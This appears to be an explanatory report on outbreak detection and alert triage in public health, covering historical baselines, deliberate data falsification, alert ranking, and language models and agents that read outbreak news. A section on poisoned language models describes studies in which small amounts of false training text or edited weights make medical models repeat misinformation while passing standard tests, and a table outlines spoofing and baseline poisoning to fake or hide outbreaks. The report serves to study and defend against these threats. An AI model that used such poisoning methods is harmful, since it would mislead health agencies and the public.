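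A percentile protects against only a few errors. If two of the counts were 40, the second-highest count, and therefore the threshold, would be 40. The other rule would then do slightly better, with a threshold of about 35. The 80th percentile could withstand three such errors, but it would also produce more alerts in ordinary weeks.

New York City's original detection method would not have flagged a 2013 rise in Legionnaires' disease in the Bronx, because cases had also risen in the same weeks of 2009. *Refining Historical Limits Method to Improve Disease Cluster Detection* (Levin-Rector, Wilson and colleagues, 2015) describes how the health department corrected this and other faults. The new version replaced any past count more than four standard deviations above the five-year average with the average for the same weeks in other years. This rule requires a long history of counts. Among only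 15 counts, none can be more than 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, because a very large count also inflates the standard deviation.

The old method also compared current counts, which included pending cases that staff would later rule out, with past counts from which staff had already removed such cases. The new version counted nearly all reports in both periods. It also repeated each analysis for four more weeks as late reports arrived, which revealed 17 clusters that the old method would have missed.

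In its first 12 weeks, the new version produced 74 alerts instead of the 134 the old one would have produced. Staff had been dismissing the old alerts without investigation because there were too many. On 24 June 2013, the new version produced five alerts instead of 16. One, which the old version would also have produced, was for 11 *Campylobacter* cases in a single neighbourhood. Investigators linked five of the patients, all young children, to two live-poultry markets.

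Levin-Rector and colleagues report that none of the new version's alerts were false, but this follows from how they defined a true cluster. They counted a cluster as true if either method flagged it and no known bias explained it, and they had designed the new version to remove those biases. The new version missed nine of the 83 clusters they counted as true. In these nine, the number of reports was not unusual, but more of them than usual were real cases.

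### Deliberate falsification

*Summary of data reported to CDC's national automated biosurveillance system, 2008* mentions three one-day jumps in hospital visits that came from artificial patient records hospitals had added during preparedness drills. The hospitals weren't trying to deceive the CDC, but the drills showed that invented records could reach the national system and look like a real increase in visits.

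Someone who deliberately falsifies data may want to cause false alarms or to hide a real outbreak. In principle, they could do either through input spoofing, which changes the current data, or data poisoning, which changes the data used to build the baseline or the model.

| | To cause false alarms | To hide an outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| **Input spoofing** | Invented patients or news reports | Deleted, altered or withheld cases |
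| **Data poisoning** | A baseline that is too low | A baseline that is too high, or a model that has learned to ignore certain cases |

In the Belfer Center's *Weaponizing Digital Health Intelligence* (2020), Bourdeaux, Abiola and colleagues discuss why a government might falsify or disrupt health data. It could hide an outbreak at home to protect trade and tourism, invent cases abroad to make another country's health officials look incompetent, or conceal a biological attack.

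Large numbers of false alarms can harm an agency even if staff correctly reject every one. England's syndromic surveillance service now assesses more than 50 alerts a day, according to *From Fax to Secure File Transfer Protocol*. If forged data produced more alerts than staff had time for, the backlog would delay the response to real ones. Raising the alert threshold would clear the backlog, but the detector would then miss small outbreaks, which may be what the forger wanted. Staff might also keep distrusting the data after the forgeries stopped.

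Much of the work of disproving a false news report falls to the country it concerns. According to *Rumor Surveillance and Avian Influenza H5N1*, WHO treated a rumour of avian influenza as false only after national authorities showed that they had investigated it properly. WHO sometimes had to help with laboratory tests. Inventing a rumour takes far less work than disproving one. *Bringing together emerging and endemic zoonoses surveillance* warns that false rumours can lead to social disruption and unwarranted sanctions, especially in countries without good surveillance. WHO set up its verification process partly to prevent unnecessary economic damage, according to *Rumors of disease in the global village* (Grein, Kamara and colleagues, 2000).

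### Experiments with false health data

Simulations with artificial outbreaks are also evidence of how detectors respond to deliberately falsified data, although researchers seldom present them that way. The Dutch system flagged nearly all the consultations that Homburg and colleagues invented, and it would presumably have flagged a forger's just as readily. Making a detector more sensitive to real outbreaks therefore tends to make it more sensitive to convincing fakes, and telling them apart requires outside evidence.

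*Adversarial Data Modeling in Epidemiology* (Su, Das and colleagues, 2026) simulates a health authority that asks people each week whether they are vaccinated and wear masks. Some people lie to avoid penalties or gain benefits. The authority can compare the answers only with the number of people in hospital, and it adjusts its advice accordingly. Such lies can be very common. In a Kenyan study the paper cites, 12 percent of people said they did not wear masks, but observers found that nearly 90 percent did not.

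The researchers ran the simulation 100 times with 10,000 people over 26 weeks. They measured when the epidemic came under control, meaning that each infected person infected fewer than one other person on average.

| Who lies | Controlled by, if few people start out protected | Controlled by, if more people start out protected |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody** | Week 17 | Week 5 |
| **Some unprotected people** | Week 24 | Week 9 |
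| **All unprotected people** | Not within 26 weeks | Week 18 |

When some people lied in their reports and few were protected at the start, hospital cases peaked about a third lower under an authority that weighed the reports against hospital data than under one that ignored the reports and acted at random. Flawed reports can therefore still be useful if an agency has another source of data that the people reporting do not control.

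Su and colleagues added false reports to real American vaccination data and compared their method with others. For some patterns of false reporting, such as coordinated lying, its errors in estimating vaccination were 21 to 72 percent lower than those of the best alternative. When the bias changed gradually, methods that treated the reports as true were more accurate. A correction can therefore make the estimates worse if the agency is wrong about how people are lying. The study concerns advice during a known epidemic, so it doesn't show how many false outbreak alerts the lies would cause.

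The closest evidence on data poisoning comes from other uses of regression. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, tested false training data on a medical model. When 2 percent of the data were false, the model's mean squared error rose to 150 percent of its normal value. In five years of weekly counts, 2 percent is about five weeks. However, the Farrington method gives less weight to unusually high past counts, so this result may not apply to it. An agency could test this by altering a copy of its own past counts and checking how far the threshold moved.

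### Poisoned language models

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 false training examples can compromise a medical AI model, usually with a success rate of at least 60 percent. It found that the number of false examples mattered more than their share of the data, so a larger training set would give little protection.

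That conclusion comes mainly from image and language models and doesn't apply to a simple baseline. In the example with a mean of 10, a single false count of 40 raised the threshold to about 28 when there were 15 past counts. With 150 similar counts, it would raise the threshold only to about 16.

Ordinary tests may not reveal that a language model has learned something false. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced 0.001 percent of a model's training text with medical misinformation. The model became significantly more likely to give harmful answers but did about as well on standard medical tests as a model trained on the original text. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that researchers inserted false biomedical facts into a model by changing 1.1 percent of its weights,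 and that the model did about as well as before on other biomedical tasks.

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) is particularly relevant to agencies that use language models to draft reports. The researchers trained a model on text that included Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of various kinds, and police had charged 24 over fires they allegedly lit on purpose. The posts made up less than 2 percent of the training text. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of the model on corrected posts or neutral text, then gave every copy the same 12 writing tasks.

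Three training runs of each version produced 36 answers per version. Copies trained on the false posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 answers, compared with three for copies trained on corrected posts and one for those trained on neutral text. Public briefings were the worst affected, with seven of nine repeating the claim, although most of the tasks never mentioned arson. Some answers left out the false number but kept the false story, so checking only the figures would have missed the error.

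In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu taught models false capital cities and then had them play a game that required knowing the real ones. Some models still preferred the true capital when asked directly but made wrong choices in the game. A few factual questions are therefore not an adequate test. An agency should give the model the work it will do, such as summarising outbreak reports, and compare the results with the originals.

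People can also spread false information without access to anyone's training data. In 2024, researchers invented an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in two blog posts and two fake research papers. Chatbots then presented it as real even though the fakes were obvious, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, the presenter says several popular chatbots might have suggested bixonimania to someone with sore, itchy eyes after too much screen time.

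Outbreak detection software that scans the web could pick up the same kind of fabricated health information as chatbots that answer health questions, although an invented outbreak at a named hospital is harder to pass off than an invented condition. *Survey of Text-based Epidemic Intelligence* (2019) had already listed malicious social media posts as a problem for detection systems.

No published experiment appears to have measured how many fabricated outbreak reports get through a working event-based system. *Epidemic Information Extraction for Event-Based Surveillance using Large Language Models* (Consoli, Markov and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could extract facts from WHO's outbreak news and ProMED, an expert-moderated outbreak reporting service. Experts had already checked those reports, so the test did not measure whether the models could spot a fake. An agency could test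 this safely by mixing fabricated reports with real ones on a system disconnected from its live alerts.

### Has anyone attacked an outbreak detector?

No deliberate attack on a public health outbreak detector appears to have been publicly confirmed. The Belfer Center paper reported no known attacks as of January 2020, and the eight attack scenarios that Abtahi and colleagues describe are projections. Governments have concealed outbreaks, as China did with SARS, but withholding reports does not require tampering with a detector. Ransomware attacks on hospitals are common, but they usually make data unavailable rather than false.

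Weak security has created opportunities to falsify data. In 2017, a whistleblower raised concerns about a BioWatch database that held test results, the locations of air collectors and plans for responding to a positive result. Government inspectors agreed that it had serious weaknesses, including poor login security. The Belfer Center paper says the program had minimal security for over a decade, but reports no faked results.

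The argument that the threat is speculative is strongest for large attacks. Investigators who call the hospital about a forged outbreak should soon discover the fraud, because there are no patients. If an attacker hides a real outbreak, the patients' doctors may still report it even if the detector raises no alert. Bourdeaux and colleagues themselves think a wholly invented outbreak would be hard to sustain, although it could cause a short panic.

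Small or slow attacks would be much harder to notice. Staff expect most alerts to be false, leave many unread and often close others without learning whether the patients existed. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that poisoning of a medical AI model would commonly go unnoticed for six to 12 months, though this is a projection. Few agencies look for such attacks, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that none have occurred.

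An attack small enough to pass for ordinary noise would probably do little damage. The main exception is an attack that gradually raises the baseline before a real outbreak, but this would require advance planning and prolonged access to the data. Accidental errors are thus a better reason to spend money on data quality, and many of the same defences also make falsification harder. Agencies could learn more about the threat by recording whether the patients were real whenever they check a false alarm with a clinic.

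### Defences and their costs

Records of where data came from help staff trace a faulty file and remove everything that arrived with it, but they can't show that the contents are true. When the CDC compared more than 9,000 records from two North Carolina hospitals with the data it had received, over 99 percent agreed. Patients invented for a drill and entered in a hospital's own system would have passed the same test, because the two sets of data would still have matched. Keeping detailed records of where data came from also takes storage and staff time, and Abtahi and colleagues warn that privacy law can make it harder to compare patients across institutions.

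Checks for sudden changes in reporting catch many accidental errors. BioSense staff examined a week of data from each new source and took corrective action if the usual number of records later changed. Data reviewers at Carnegie Mellon University use their system to find data errors. However, a large outbreak also changes the number of records, so a program that automatically discards unusual data could discard evidence of the outbreak.

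Restricting an analysis to reliable hospitals has a similar drawback, because a detector can't find an outbreak in a place it leaves out. *Heat-Related Emergency Department Visits During the Northwestern Heat Wave* used only hospitals with consistent reporting and fairly complete diagnoses, so that changes in participation would not distort the comparison between years. *Impact of the COVID-19 Vaccination Program on case incidence, emergency department visits* left out seven states, including California, because their emergency data were missing or incomplete. Leaving out states may be acceptable when researchers are studying a national trend.

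Comparing independent sources is the strongest technical defence against falsified data, since a forger would have to falsify all of them consistently. However, waiting for a second source delays the response, and a small outbreak may appear in only one. The sources must also be independent. Data on emergency visits and admissions may come from the same hospital software, and a dozen news articles may repeat one false report. In the 1980s, Soviet agents planted a story in a small Indian newspaper claiming that the United States had created HIV, then cited it in articles elsewhere, so counting articles would have made the lie look increasingly well confirmed.

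Comparing several AI models has the same weakness, because models trained on the same web pages can share an error. Abtahi and colleagues propose that staff review cases where different models, or old and new versions of one model, disagree. They have not tested the proposal or worked out its cost, and each disagreement would give staff another alert to check. The Belfer Center paper recommends two-factor login and limits on who can change data, neither of which would add alerts.

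## Tests of ranking and machine sorting of alerts

Staff who can't check every alert can rank them and check the most likely outbreaks first. If the hypothetical agency checked five of its ten or so daily alerts at random, it would find, on average, eight of the 16 outbreaks that its looser threshold flags each year. If staff could rank every real outbreak in the top half of each day's alerts, the same five checks a day would find all 16. Health departments and researchers have tried sorting alerts with simple rules, statistical ranking, models trained on past decisions, and language models.

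### Ranking rules in Virginia

Virginia's health department began by filtering out alerts based on small counts, according to Coletta, Plagenhoef and colleagues (2007), in *Resolving the ‘Boy Who Cried Wolf’ Syndrome*. Two epidemiologists separately examined two years of graphs for 120 combinations of six syndromes, four areas and five age groups. For each combination, they used their judgement to choose the smallest count that would interest them. The program then suppressed alerts for counts below that minimum, even if they were statistically unusual.

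Such a filter will miss any outbreak that stays small. To compensate, the department tried a separate list of individual patients who might matter on their own, such as someone with bloody diarrhoea or a young adult admitted to hospital. Coletta and colleagues did not report how many alerts the filter removed or whether any of those were real.

In 2008, Virginia's staff experimented with ranking alerts. Their results contributed to an ESSENCE function called myAlerts, which lets users set their own conditions for an alert. Coletta and Zhou later ranked the CDC's national list of about 35,000 alerts a week. An alert ranked higher if the count was large, if the same county and syndrome had produced other alerts, or if those alerts were recent and close together. Another criterion was the size of the excess,

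(*O* − *E*)² / *E*,

where *O* is the observed count and *E* the expected one. A town that expects one visit and has four scores 9, while a county that expects 100 and has 120 scores only 4. This criterion therefore favours the town, but the one based on the count itself favours the county.

| | Top 5% of alerts | Other 95% |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of alerts** | 1,684 | 31,265 |
| **Average daily count** | 27 | 5 |
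| **Average expected count** | 17 | 3 |
| **Average p-value** | 0.0036 | 0.0207 |
| **Average alerts over eight days** | 8 | 5 |

Most of these differences follow from the ranking rules, so they don't show that the top alerts were more likely to be real. The 20 highest-ranked alerts are better evidence because they included clusters that health departments needed to know about, such as the health workers exposed to meningococcal disease. Coletta and Zhou did not check a sample of the other 95 percent of alerts, which had an average count of only five. If those alerts included many similar clusters, the ranking would have saved time mainly by keeping reviewers from seeing them.

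The health system for American veterans, with 152 medical centres and nearly 800 clinics, had a similar problem. *Hierarchical Filtering of ESSENCE for Routine, Distributed Disease Monitoring* says that investigating every alert was impractical and that the national total could hide important ones. The plan was to adapt the alerts for a small headquarters team that monitored the whole country and for infection specialists who monitored their own facilities.

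### How Carnegie Mellon ranks millions of data points

The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University collects American health data for officials, modellers and journalists. The data include reported cases, hospital admissions and less direct measures such as insurance claims. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group tried to monitor up to five million data points a day for outbreaks and errors.

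A conventional detector produced tens of thousands of alerts a day, and grouping them, for example by type of data, hid important ones. The reviewers stopped using the alerts and went back to browsing the data by hand, which they did for 120 weeks. They chose what to check based on intuition or the news, and missed important events, especially in smaller regions and in data that the screen did not show first.

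Joshi and colleagues argue that part of the problem was the threshold. An alert just above the threshold looked the same as one far above it. When the alerts were uninteresting, reviewers couldn't tell whether the day was calm or the threshold was wrong. The new system ranks data points by how far they depart from their expected values, with no fixed threshold, and reviewers read down the list for as long as they think it worthwhile.

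The ranking method comes from an earlier paper by Joshi, Townes and colleagues (2024), *Outlier Ranking in Large-Scale Public Health Streams*. It works in four steps:

1. Estimate each value from the days around it, giving the nearest days the most weight.
2. Score the gap between the estimate and the actual value as |(*l* − *m*)/*σ*| × log(*n*) × log(*P*). Here *l* is the gap, *m* and *σ* are the median and standard deviation of past gaps in the same series, *n* is the length of the series and *P* is the region's population.
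3. Sort regions into 369 groups of neighbours, such as the counties in one hospital region. Find the highest score in each group on each of 28 days, from two weeks before the date in question to two weeks after, if those data exist yet.
4. Compare the new score with these roughly 10,300 high scores, and rank it by the share that it exceeds.

The third step reduces false alarms the most. If some hospitals report so erratically that they produce high scores every week, those scores become part of the comparison, and another high score no longer stands out. With an older ranking method, about 14,000 data points a day tied for first place. The new method reduced this to about 21, few enough for reviewers to read them all.

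During a national influenza wave, the method gives many regions high scores at once, so a separate local outbreak would have to be more extreme to reach the top of the ranking. A slow outbreak may also rank low because each day looks much like the days around it. The developers noticed that, for trends lasting more than a week, the scores did not match the reviewers' priorities, but the reviewers still preferred this simple method to a slower, more accurate one.

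In the 2024 study, 17 people who regularly used health data ranked examples by importance, and their rankings matched the new method's much better than any alternative's. However, the researchers had chosen examples to which the new method gave clearly different scores, which favoured it. In a fairer, week-long test, reviewers first read ten data points chosen at random from those tied for first place under the older method, then the new method's top ten. They found four times as many worth investigating in the new method's list.

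### Did the new system save time?

The 2025 evaluation lasted three months. Reviewers used the ranked list in a new interface with maps, graphs of neighbouring regions and a form for recording events. The researchers then added, one at a time, filters, summary panels showing where high scores were concentrated, and a display of how scores changed as data providers revised their figures.

Joshi and colleagues report that reviewers using a new interface recorded events 54 times as fast as when they browsed by hand, and about five times as fast as during the 30 weeks when they used the ranked list on a simple web page. The paper's conclusion gives the second figure as six. Dividing 54 by five or six suggests that reviewers worked nine to 11 times as fast with ranking alone as they did by hand, close to the 9.1 times in the 2024 paper. The rest of the gain came with the interface, which reduced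 the time reviewers spent scrolling, sorting and writing notes.

The 54-fold gain is relative to browsing the data by hand, although the paper's abstract describes it as an improvement on alert-based methods. The reviewers had already stopped using alerts. Browsing by hand was extremely slow, and volunteers who did it in the 2024 paper found at most one event every 30 minutes. If the later reviewers started at that rate, a 54-fold gain would mean one event every 33 seconds. In that time, a reviewer could note that a data point looks important but could not call a hospital about it.

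Events per minute is also an imperfect measure of useful work. One outbreak can appear in several counties, in the state total, and in both doctor visits and hospital admissions, so reviewers might record it many times. They could link these records into what the paper calls a "meta-event", such as repeated jumps in respiratory illness across several parts of Puerto Rico. They recorded no meta-events while browsing, two with the simple list, and more once they had the summary panels.

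Many of the recorded events were faults in the data. The scoring formula treats values that are too high and too low alike, so a hospital that stops reporting can rank as high as one with a surge of patients. Finding such faults is part of Delphi's job, because other organisations build forecasts on its data, but a health department looking for outbreaks would benefit less from finding them. Joshi and colleagues do not say what share of the events were outbreaks, so the 54-fold gain can't be converted into outbreaks found per hour.

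Only three reviewers took part, and the system's developers also evaluated it. They registered their methods and measures in advance, which made it harder to pick the most flattering results afterwards. But they introduced the changes in sequence, so practice, the season and data outages could all have affected the speed. Having reviewers alternate between versions from week to week would have better separated these influences from the effects of the changes.

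The study also had no measure of missed outbreaks. The researchers counted how often reviewers corrected their own records and found no corrections during the evaluation. The records may have been accurate, or nobody may have noticed the errors. Either way, the count doesn't cover events too far down the list for anyone to read. The researchers could have compared the rankings with outbreaks that state health departments later confirmed, or added artificial outbreaks and checked where they ranked.

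Even so, practice or the season is unlikely to explain all of a gain this large, and the reviewers chose to keep using the system. There is good evidence that it helped a small team find unusual data faster, but much weaker evidence that it helps health departments respond to outbreaks. Reviewers recorded up to 49 events in a session, compared with one or two when they browsed by hand, and someone has to investigate the additional events.

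### Learning from past decisions in England

The Carnegie Mellon method ranks data by how unusual they are, but an unusual count may be unimportant. Another approach is to train a model on how experts responded to earlier alerts. Lake and colleagues tried this with the English service's record of 67,505 alerts, which led to 62 notifications to public health colleagues and 380 decisions to keep monitoring.

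The researchers tested five models based on Bayes' theorem. The simplest, naive Bayes, counts how often each feature of an alert occurred with each decision, such as how often alerts that led to notification came from the telephone helpline. It then combines these frequencies into a probability for each decision, treating the features as independent once the decision is known. The more complex models allow some features to depend on one another. The researchers divided the record at random into ten parts, trained each model on nine and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until they had used every part for testing.

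Naive Bayes matched the experts' decisions on 99.1 percent of alerts, but a program that always chose "no action" would have matched them on 99.3 percent without identifying any that needed action. The table, calculated from Lake and colleagues' results, therefore shows what would happen if staff read only the alerts that a model marked for notification or monitoring.

| Model | Alerts left to read | Notifications missed, of 62 | Monitoring decisions missed, of 380 |
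|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive Bayes** | 864 | 8 | 69 |
| **Tree-augmented** | 448 | 14 | 141 |
| **Tree-augmented, lower threshold** | 653 | 11 | 98 |
| **Multinet** | 343 | 32 | 206 |
| **Multinet, weighted for rare decisions** | 1,266 | 2 | 57 |

Lake and colleagues recommend naive Bayes because it identified the most notifications exactly, 32 of the 62. The weighted multinet looks better for filtering. It would leave less than 2 percent of the alerts to read and miss only two notifications, because it marked most of those it didn't identify exactly at least for monitoring. With only 62 notifications, though, a difference of six between models could partly be luck.

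This filter would have saved far less work than the table suggests. Thirteen of the 25 features came from the experts' own assessment, including the scores analysts give at triage. One of the most informative was whether the analyst had asked a consultant epidemiologist to look at the alert. So an analyst would have to assess each alert before the model could use these features. To find out how much triage a model could replace, the researchers would have to test it with only the 12 features available beforehand, such as the syndrome, region and day of the week.

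Lake and colleagues propose a more modest use, in which an analyst would enter the usual information and see the probability of each decision, such as 1 percent for notification, 3 percent for monitoring and 96 percent for no action. This could show new staff what experienced colleagues had done in similar cases, but it would add a step to the work.

### How a model can repeat past mistakes

A model trained on expert decisions learns which alerts experts pursued, and those may not be the ones that were real. Suppose English analysts had wrongly dismissed ten alerts about a rare illness in one region. The test would count a model as correct on all ten if it also dismissed them, so a model that correctly flagged them would score lower.

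The "no action" labels were especially weak. Only 592 of the 67,505 records contained a decision, and Lake and colleagues counted every blank as "no action". This was reasonable, since analysts had little reason to write anything about an alert they dismissed. But 99.8 percent of the "no action" labels were blanks, and some of those may have been alerts that staff never properly considered. Lake and colleagues acknowledge that the recorded decisions may also have been wrong and that analysts sometimes disagreed.

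Dividing the record at random may also have made the models look better than they are. An event that lasts a week can produce alerts on several days, and some of these could end up in the training data and others in the test data. Training on the first 18 months and testing on the rest would be closer to how an agency would use the models.

Using such a model as a filter could make past omissions permanent. Staff would no longer see the alerts it filtered out, so they would never record a decision that contradicted it, and each round of training would reinforce the old pattern. Lake and colleagues suggest retraining regularly and giving old decisions less weight, which would help keep the model current as analysts learn but would not help with alerts they no longer see. New diseases are also a problem because there are no past decisions about them.

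An agency can reduce this risk by sending staff a random sample of the dismissed alerts. At 100 alerts a day, a 1 percent sample would add about one alert a day to their work. The agency could also train the model on confirmed outbreaks instead of decisions, as Zacher and Czogiel did in Germany.

### Language models that read outbreak news

The developer of India's Health Sentinel says the tool could cut manual work by 98 percent, but researchers have mostly tested how accurately language models read articles, without measuring how much time they save.

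In *Media-Derived Epidemic Intelligence for Avian Influenza*, Paudyal, Deschinkel and colleagues tested a model on 85,381 articles about bird flu in 28 European countries from January 2021 to January 2026. A keyword search for bird flu also finds irrelevant articles, such as recipes and reports on egg prices. The model kept 43,416 articles, which cut the reading by about half.

To check the model's filtering, one expert labelled 400 randomly chosen articles. The model had kept 90 percent of the relevant ones, and 80 percent of those it kept were relevant. If these rates applied to the whole collection, the model would have kept about 8,700 irrelevant articles and discarded about 3,900 relevant ones.

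When the model wrongly discards a tenth of the articles, its chance of missing an outbreak depends on how many articles cover it. If its errors are independent, it would miss an outbreak covered by three articles only once in a thousand times, but one covered by a single article in a local newspaper one time in ten. Early warnings are more likely to rest on a single article, and errors may be more common in languages that the model handles poorly.

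The model was less accurate at extracting details. It correctly identified only 52 percent of the locations that the expert had recorded, and staff need the location to know whom to call. The model can also let false alarms through. In one example from the paper, it classified an article as a warning about dead wild birds, even though it summarized the article as being about bird flu raising the price of animal feed for a charity in the French town of Grimaud.

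Paudyal and colleagues also report that the outbreak start dates they extracted from news articles were 13 to 14 days earlier than official notifications. An article may appear a week after the first birds die, so a person reading the news could have much less than 13 days' warning.

Yang, Talaei and colleagues (2026), in *PandemIQ Llama*, ran a larger test on the language model behind the BEACON reporting programme, asking it 30 questions about each of 1,508 outbreak reports. After training on the task, the model answered 86 percent correctly, compared with 79 percent for GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model from OpenAI that had no such training. The BEACON model identified the disease correctly 93 percent of the time but the number of cases only 73 percent of the time. Someone who read only its summaries could easily misjudge the size of an outbreak.

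Experts had already checked the reports, as in Consoli and colleagues' test, so the model did not have to separate real outbreaks from rumours. The test did not measure reviewers' workload either. The researchers recommend that experts oversee the model's output because it can invent facts.

Social media posts are harder to label because nobody knows whether most of the people who write them are ill. *Use of Large Language Models to Classify Epidemiological Characteristics* (2025) tested how well language models could judge the probability, size and severity of an outbreak from real posts and from posts about eye infections generated from templates. The correct answers for the template posts were known in advance, so errors on them could be measured exactly, but they are probably easier to classify than real posts with jokes, slang and secondhand stories.

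Most of these tests used small or old models. Newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes with places and case numbers and remove more recipes and duplicates, but they would not show whether a newspaper's report was true, since that depends on evidence from outside the article.

### Can groups of AI agents verify alerts?

An AI agent can look for some of this outside evidence by searching databases and using other software. In *ARIES* (Wattamwar and Akwafuo, 2026), a "manager" agent divides a question among three others, which search medical papers, CDC statistics and WHO outbreak reports. The manager then looks for contradictions, such as WHO rating a risk as low while CDC data show a jump in deaths.

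Wattamwar and Akwafuo tried four combinations of language models on one question about mpox. The answers ranged from 323 to 2,962 words and cited between 3 and 20 sources. The researchers preferred the longest answer but did not check whether any of the four was correct. The shortest had placeholders such as "Link to relevant studies" instead of links, so a reader could not have checked it. They conclude that the system is faster than manual work and better at checking sources against one another, but they report no comparison with people.

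ARIES also relies largely on information others have already verified. WHO publishes outbreak reports after assessing an event, so searching them can't confirm a rumour that appeared this morning. The search could still help staff find out whether an alert concerns an outbreak WHO already knows about, which would spare them some unnecessary calls.

In *AI Agents and Epidemic Intelligence on Respiratory Infectious Diseases*, Yang, Shan and colleagues (2026) propose agents that would check alerts against fresh data. If emergency visits for respiratory illness rose, an agent might look for similar rises nearby or for another explanation. It would pass the alert to a person only when several sources agreed. They illustrate this with an imaginary outbreak in which people post about severe coughs and dying poultry while an unidentified virus appears in the local wastewater.

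Suppose the invented agency had two independent sources for each series, each with the looser threshold's 80 percent sensitivity and 1 percent false-alarm rate. Under this proposal, requiring both sources to raise an alert would cut false alarms from 3,650 to about 37 a year and reduce the number of outbreaks flagged from 16 to 13 of the 20. The stricter threshold on a single source produced more false alarms (365) and flagged fewer outbreaks (12).

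Real data sources are seldom independent. A winter wave of influenza raises emergency visits, medicine sales and internet searches together, so all three would trigger an alert that needs no action. Requiring a rise in more than one source would also miss small outbreaks that appear in only one, particularly in rural areas without wastewater testing.

A June 2026 blog post, *Six AI Frontiers as Global Public Good*, says that outbreak monitoring systems around the world already use AI agents, with people still overseeing them. Widespread use would show that agencies find agents promising, but not how many real outbreaks the agents discard. To measure how many they discard, researchers could run agents on a year of old alerts with known outcomes, using only the information available at the time, and compare the agents' decisions with the staff's.

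### Where to stop reading

When alerts are ranked, someone still has to decide how far down the list to read. At Carnegie Mellon, reviewers in the earlier study read the top 20 to 25 data points each day. In the later study they could stop whenever they liked, and when they stopped depended partly on how serious the last few items had seemed and how much attention they had left. A fixed cutoff of 25 gives reviewers 25 items to read even on a day when nothing is wrong, and on a bad day it could exclude an outbreak ranked 26th.

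In principle, staff working down a ranked list of alerts should stop when the next alert's chance of being real falls below *C*/*L*, the cost of investigating it divided by the loss that a successful investigation would avert. Suppose an agency's records show that 20 percent of alerts in the top ten are real, 2 percent of those ranked 11th to 50th, and 0.1 percent of those further down. If *C*/*L* is 1 percent, staff should investigate the first 50. For a catastrophic disease, even the lowest group could be worth checking, so alerts for that disease may need a separate list.

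The Carnegie Mellon score measures how extreme a value is compared with other recent values, not the probability that an outbreak is real. To learn how often alerts at each rank turn out to be real outbreaks, an agency would have to record their outcomes. It would also have to check some alerts ranked below the point where it usually stops, or it would have no data on what it was missing.

Alerts from small places are the most likely to go unread. The 2024 version of the Carnegie Mellon method multiplies the score by the logarithm of the place's population. If their data series are equally long, a county of 10,000 people therefore needs a departure 1.75 times as unusual as a state of ten million does to get the same score. The developers included population because reviewers gave priority to larger places, and a large outbreak in a city usually affects more people. But some of the officials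 and others who used Delphi's data worried that an AI system would overlook their regions, because older alerting methods had often overlooked small populations.

Local lists would help, because a county epidemiologist could read the highest-ranked alerts for that county even if none made the national list. The Carnegie Mellon filters let reviewers look at one region at a time. However, if each of about 3,000 American counties read its top five alerts every day, they would read 105,000 a week in total, three times as many as on the CDC's national list. An agency with less time could reserve a few places on the daily list for small areas, chosen in rotation or at random, though it would then read slightly fewer alerts from large cities.

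## Human review and rules for acting on alerts

Agency staff have to decide how much evidence they need before acting on an alert. Some agencies leave this to individual judgement. Others have written rules, such as requiring a phone call before staff close an alert or a formal risk assessment before they warn the public.

### Matching the response to the evidence

WHO's *Early warning alert and response in emergencies* (2024) recommends the same steps for every report, whether it comes from a case count or a village leader. It uses "alert" only for an event that staff have verified and assessed.

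| Starting point | What staff do | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| **Signal** | Verify it | Discard it, monitor it or accept it as an event |
| **Event** | Assess the risk | Discard it, monitor it or confirm it as an alert |
| **Alert** | Respond | Outbreak investigation, control measures, search for more cases |

Staff can monitor an alert when the evidence is weak, instead of ignoring it or launching a full response. They can also introduce control measures in stages, starting with general ones before they know the cause. For example, cleaning a water supply helps against several diarrhoeal diseases, while cholera vaccination makes sense only for cholera.

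WHO follows a similar order. It makes an initial risk assessment of every event it verifies, and a deeper one if the country may need WHO's operational support (WHO's *Alert and response*). In an emergency, it grades the severity, releases funds and deploys field teams within 48 hours (WHO's *Rapidly detecting and responding to health emergencies*).

The 2012 London Olympics provide some of the best figures on how much staged review reduces the number of alerts reaching decision-makers. The English service developed its two-stage scoring for the Games, according to the official *Syndromic Surveillance London 2012 report*. *Novel public health risk assessment process developed to support syndromic surveillance* (Smith, Elliot and colleagues, 2016) reports that 350,674 statistical tests between 2 July and 12 September produced 4,118 alerts, about 56 a day. Staff passed 122 of these, fewer than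 two a day, to the incident directors.

With a 1 percent false-alarm rate, that many tests would produce about 3,500 alerts by chance, so most of the rejected alerts were probably noise. The figures don't show whether the reviewers chose the right 122. The reviewers' standards seem to have changed with the circumstances. They passed on one alert in 34 during the Games, but only about one in 1,000 from 2013 to 2015. Officials wanted early news and reassurance during the Olympics, which may have made reviewers more willing to pass alerts on.

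This kind of review needs permanent funding. *From Fax to Secure File Transfer Protocol* describes how England hired more people for the Games, and how a lasting budget increase let the service keep its new methods afterwards.

### Written rules in Britain and China

The UK Health Security Agency's *Epidemic intelligence activities*, updated in September 2025, describes how the agency's scientists handle outbreak news. Each weekday they search WHO's news-scanning system and about 50 other sources. They look for official confirmation where possible, and record the date, source, place and a confidence rating in a database. They then ask whether the event is unusual, severe, likely to cross borders, likely to disrupt travel or trade, beyond local capacity to contain, or possibly deliberate. They may still monitor an event that meets none of these criteria.

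The words "where possible" matter because a government that wanted to hide an outbreak could block the response if staff could act only on official confirmation. UKHSA also logs and closely monitors reports of illness without a diagnosis, because COVID-19, the West African Ebola epidemic and Zika in the Americas all first appeared in such reports. The published procedure does not include recording whether each event proved real, so it provides no direct way to calculate a false-alarm rate.

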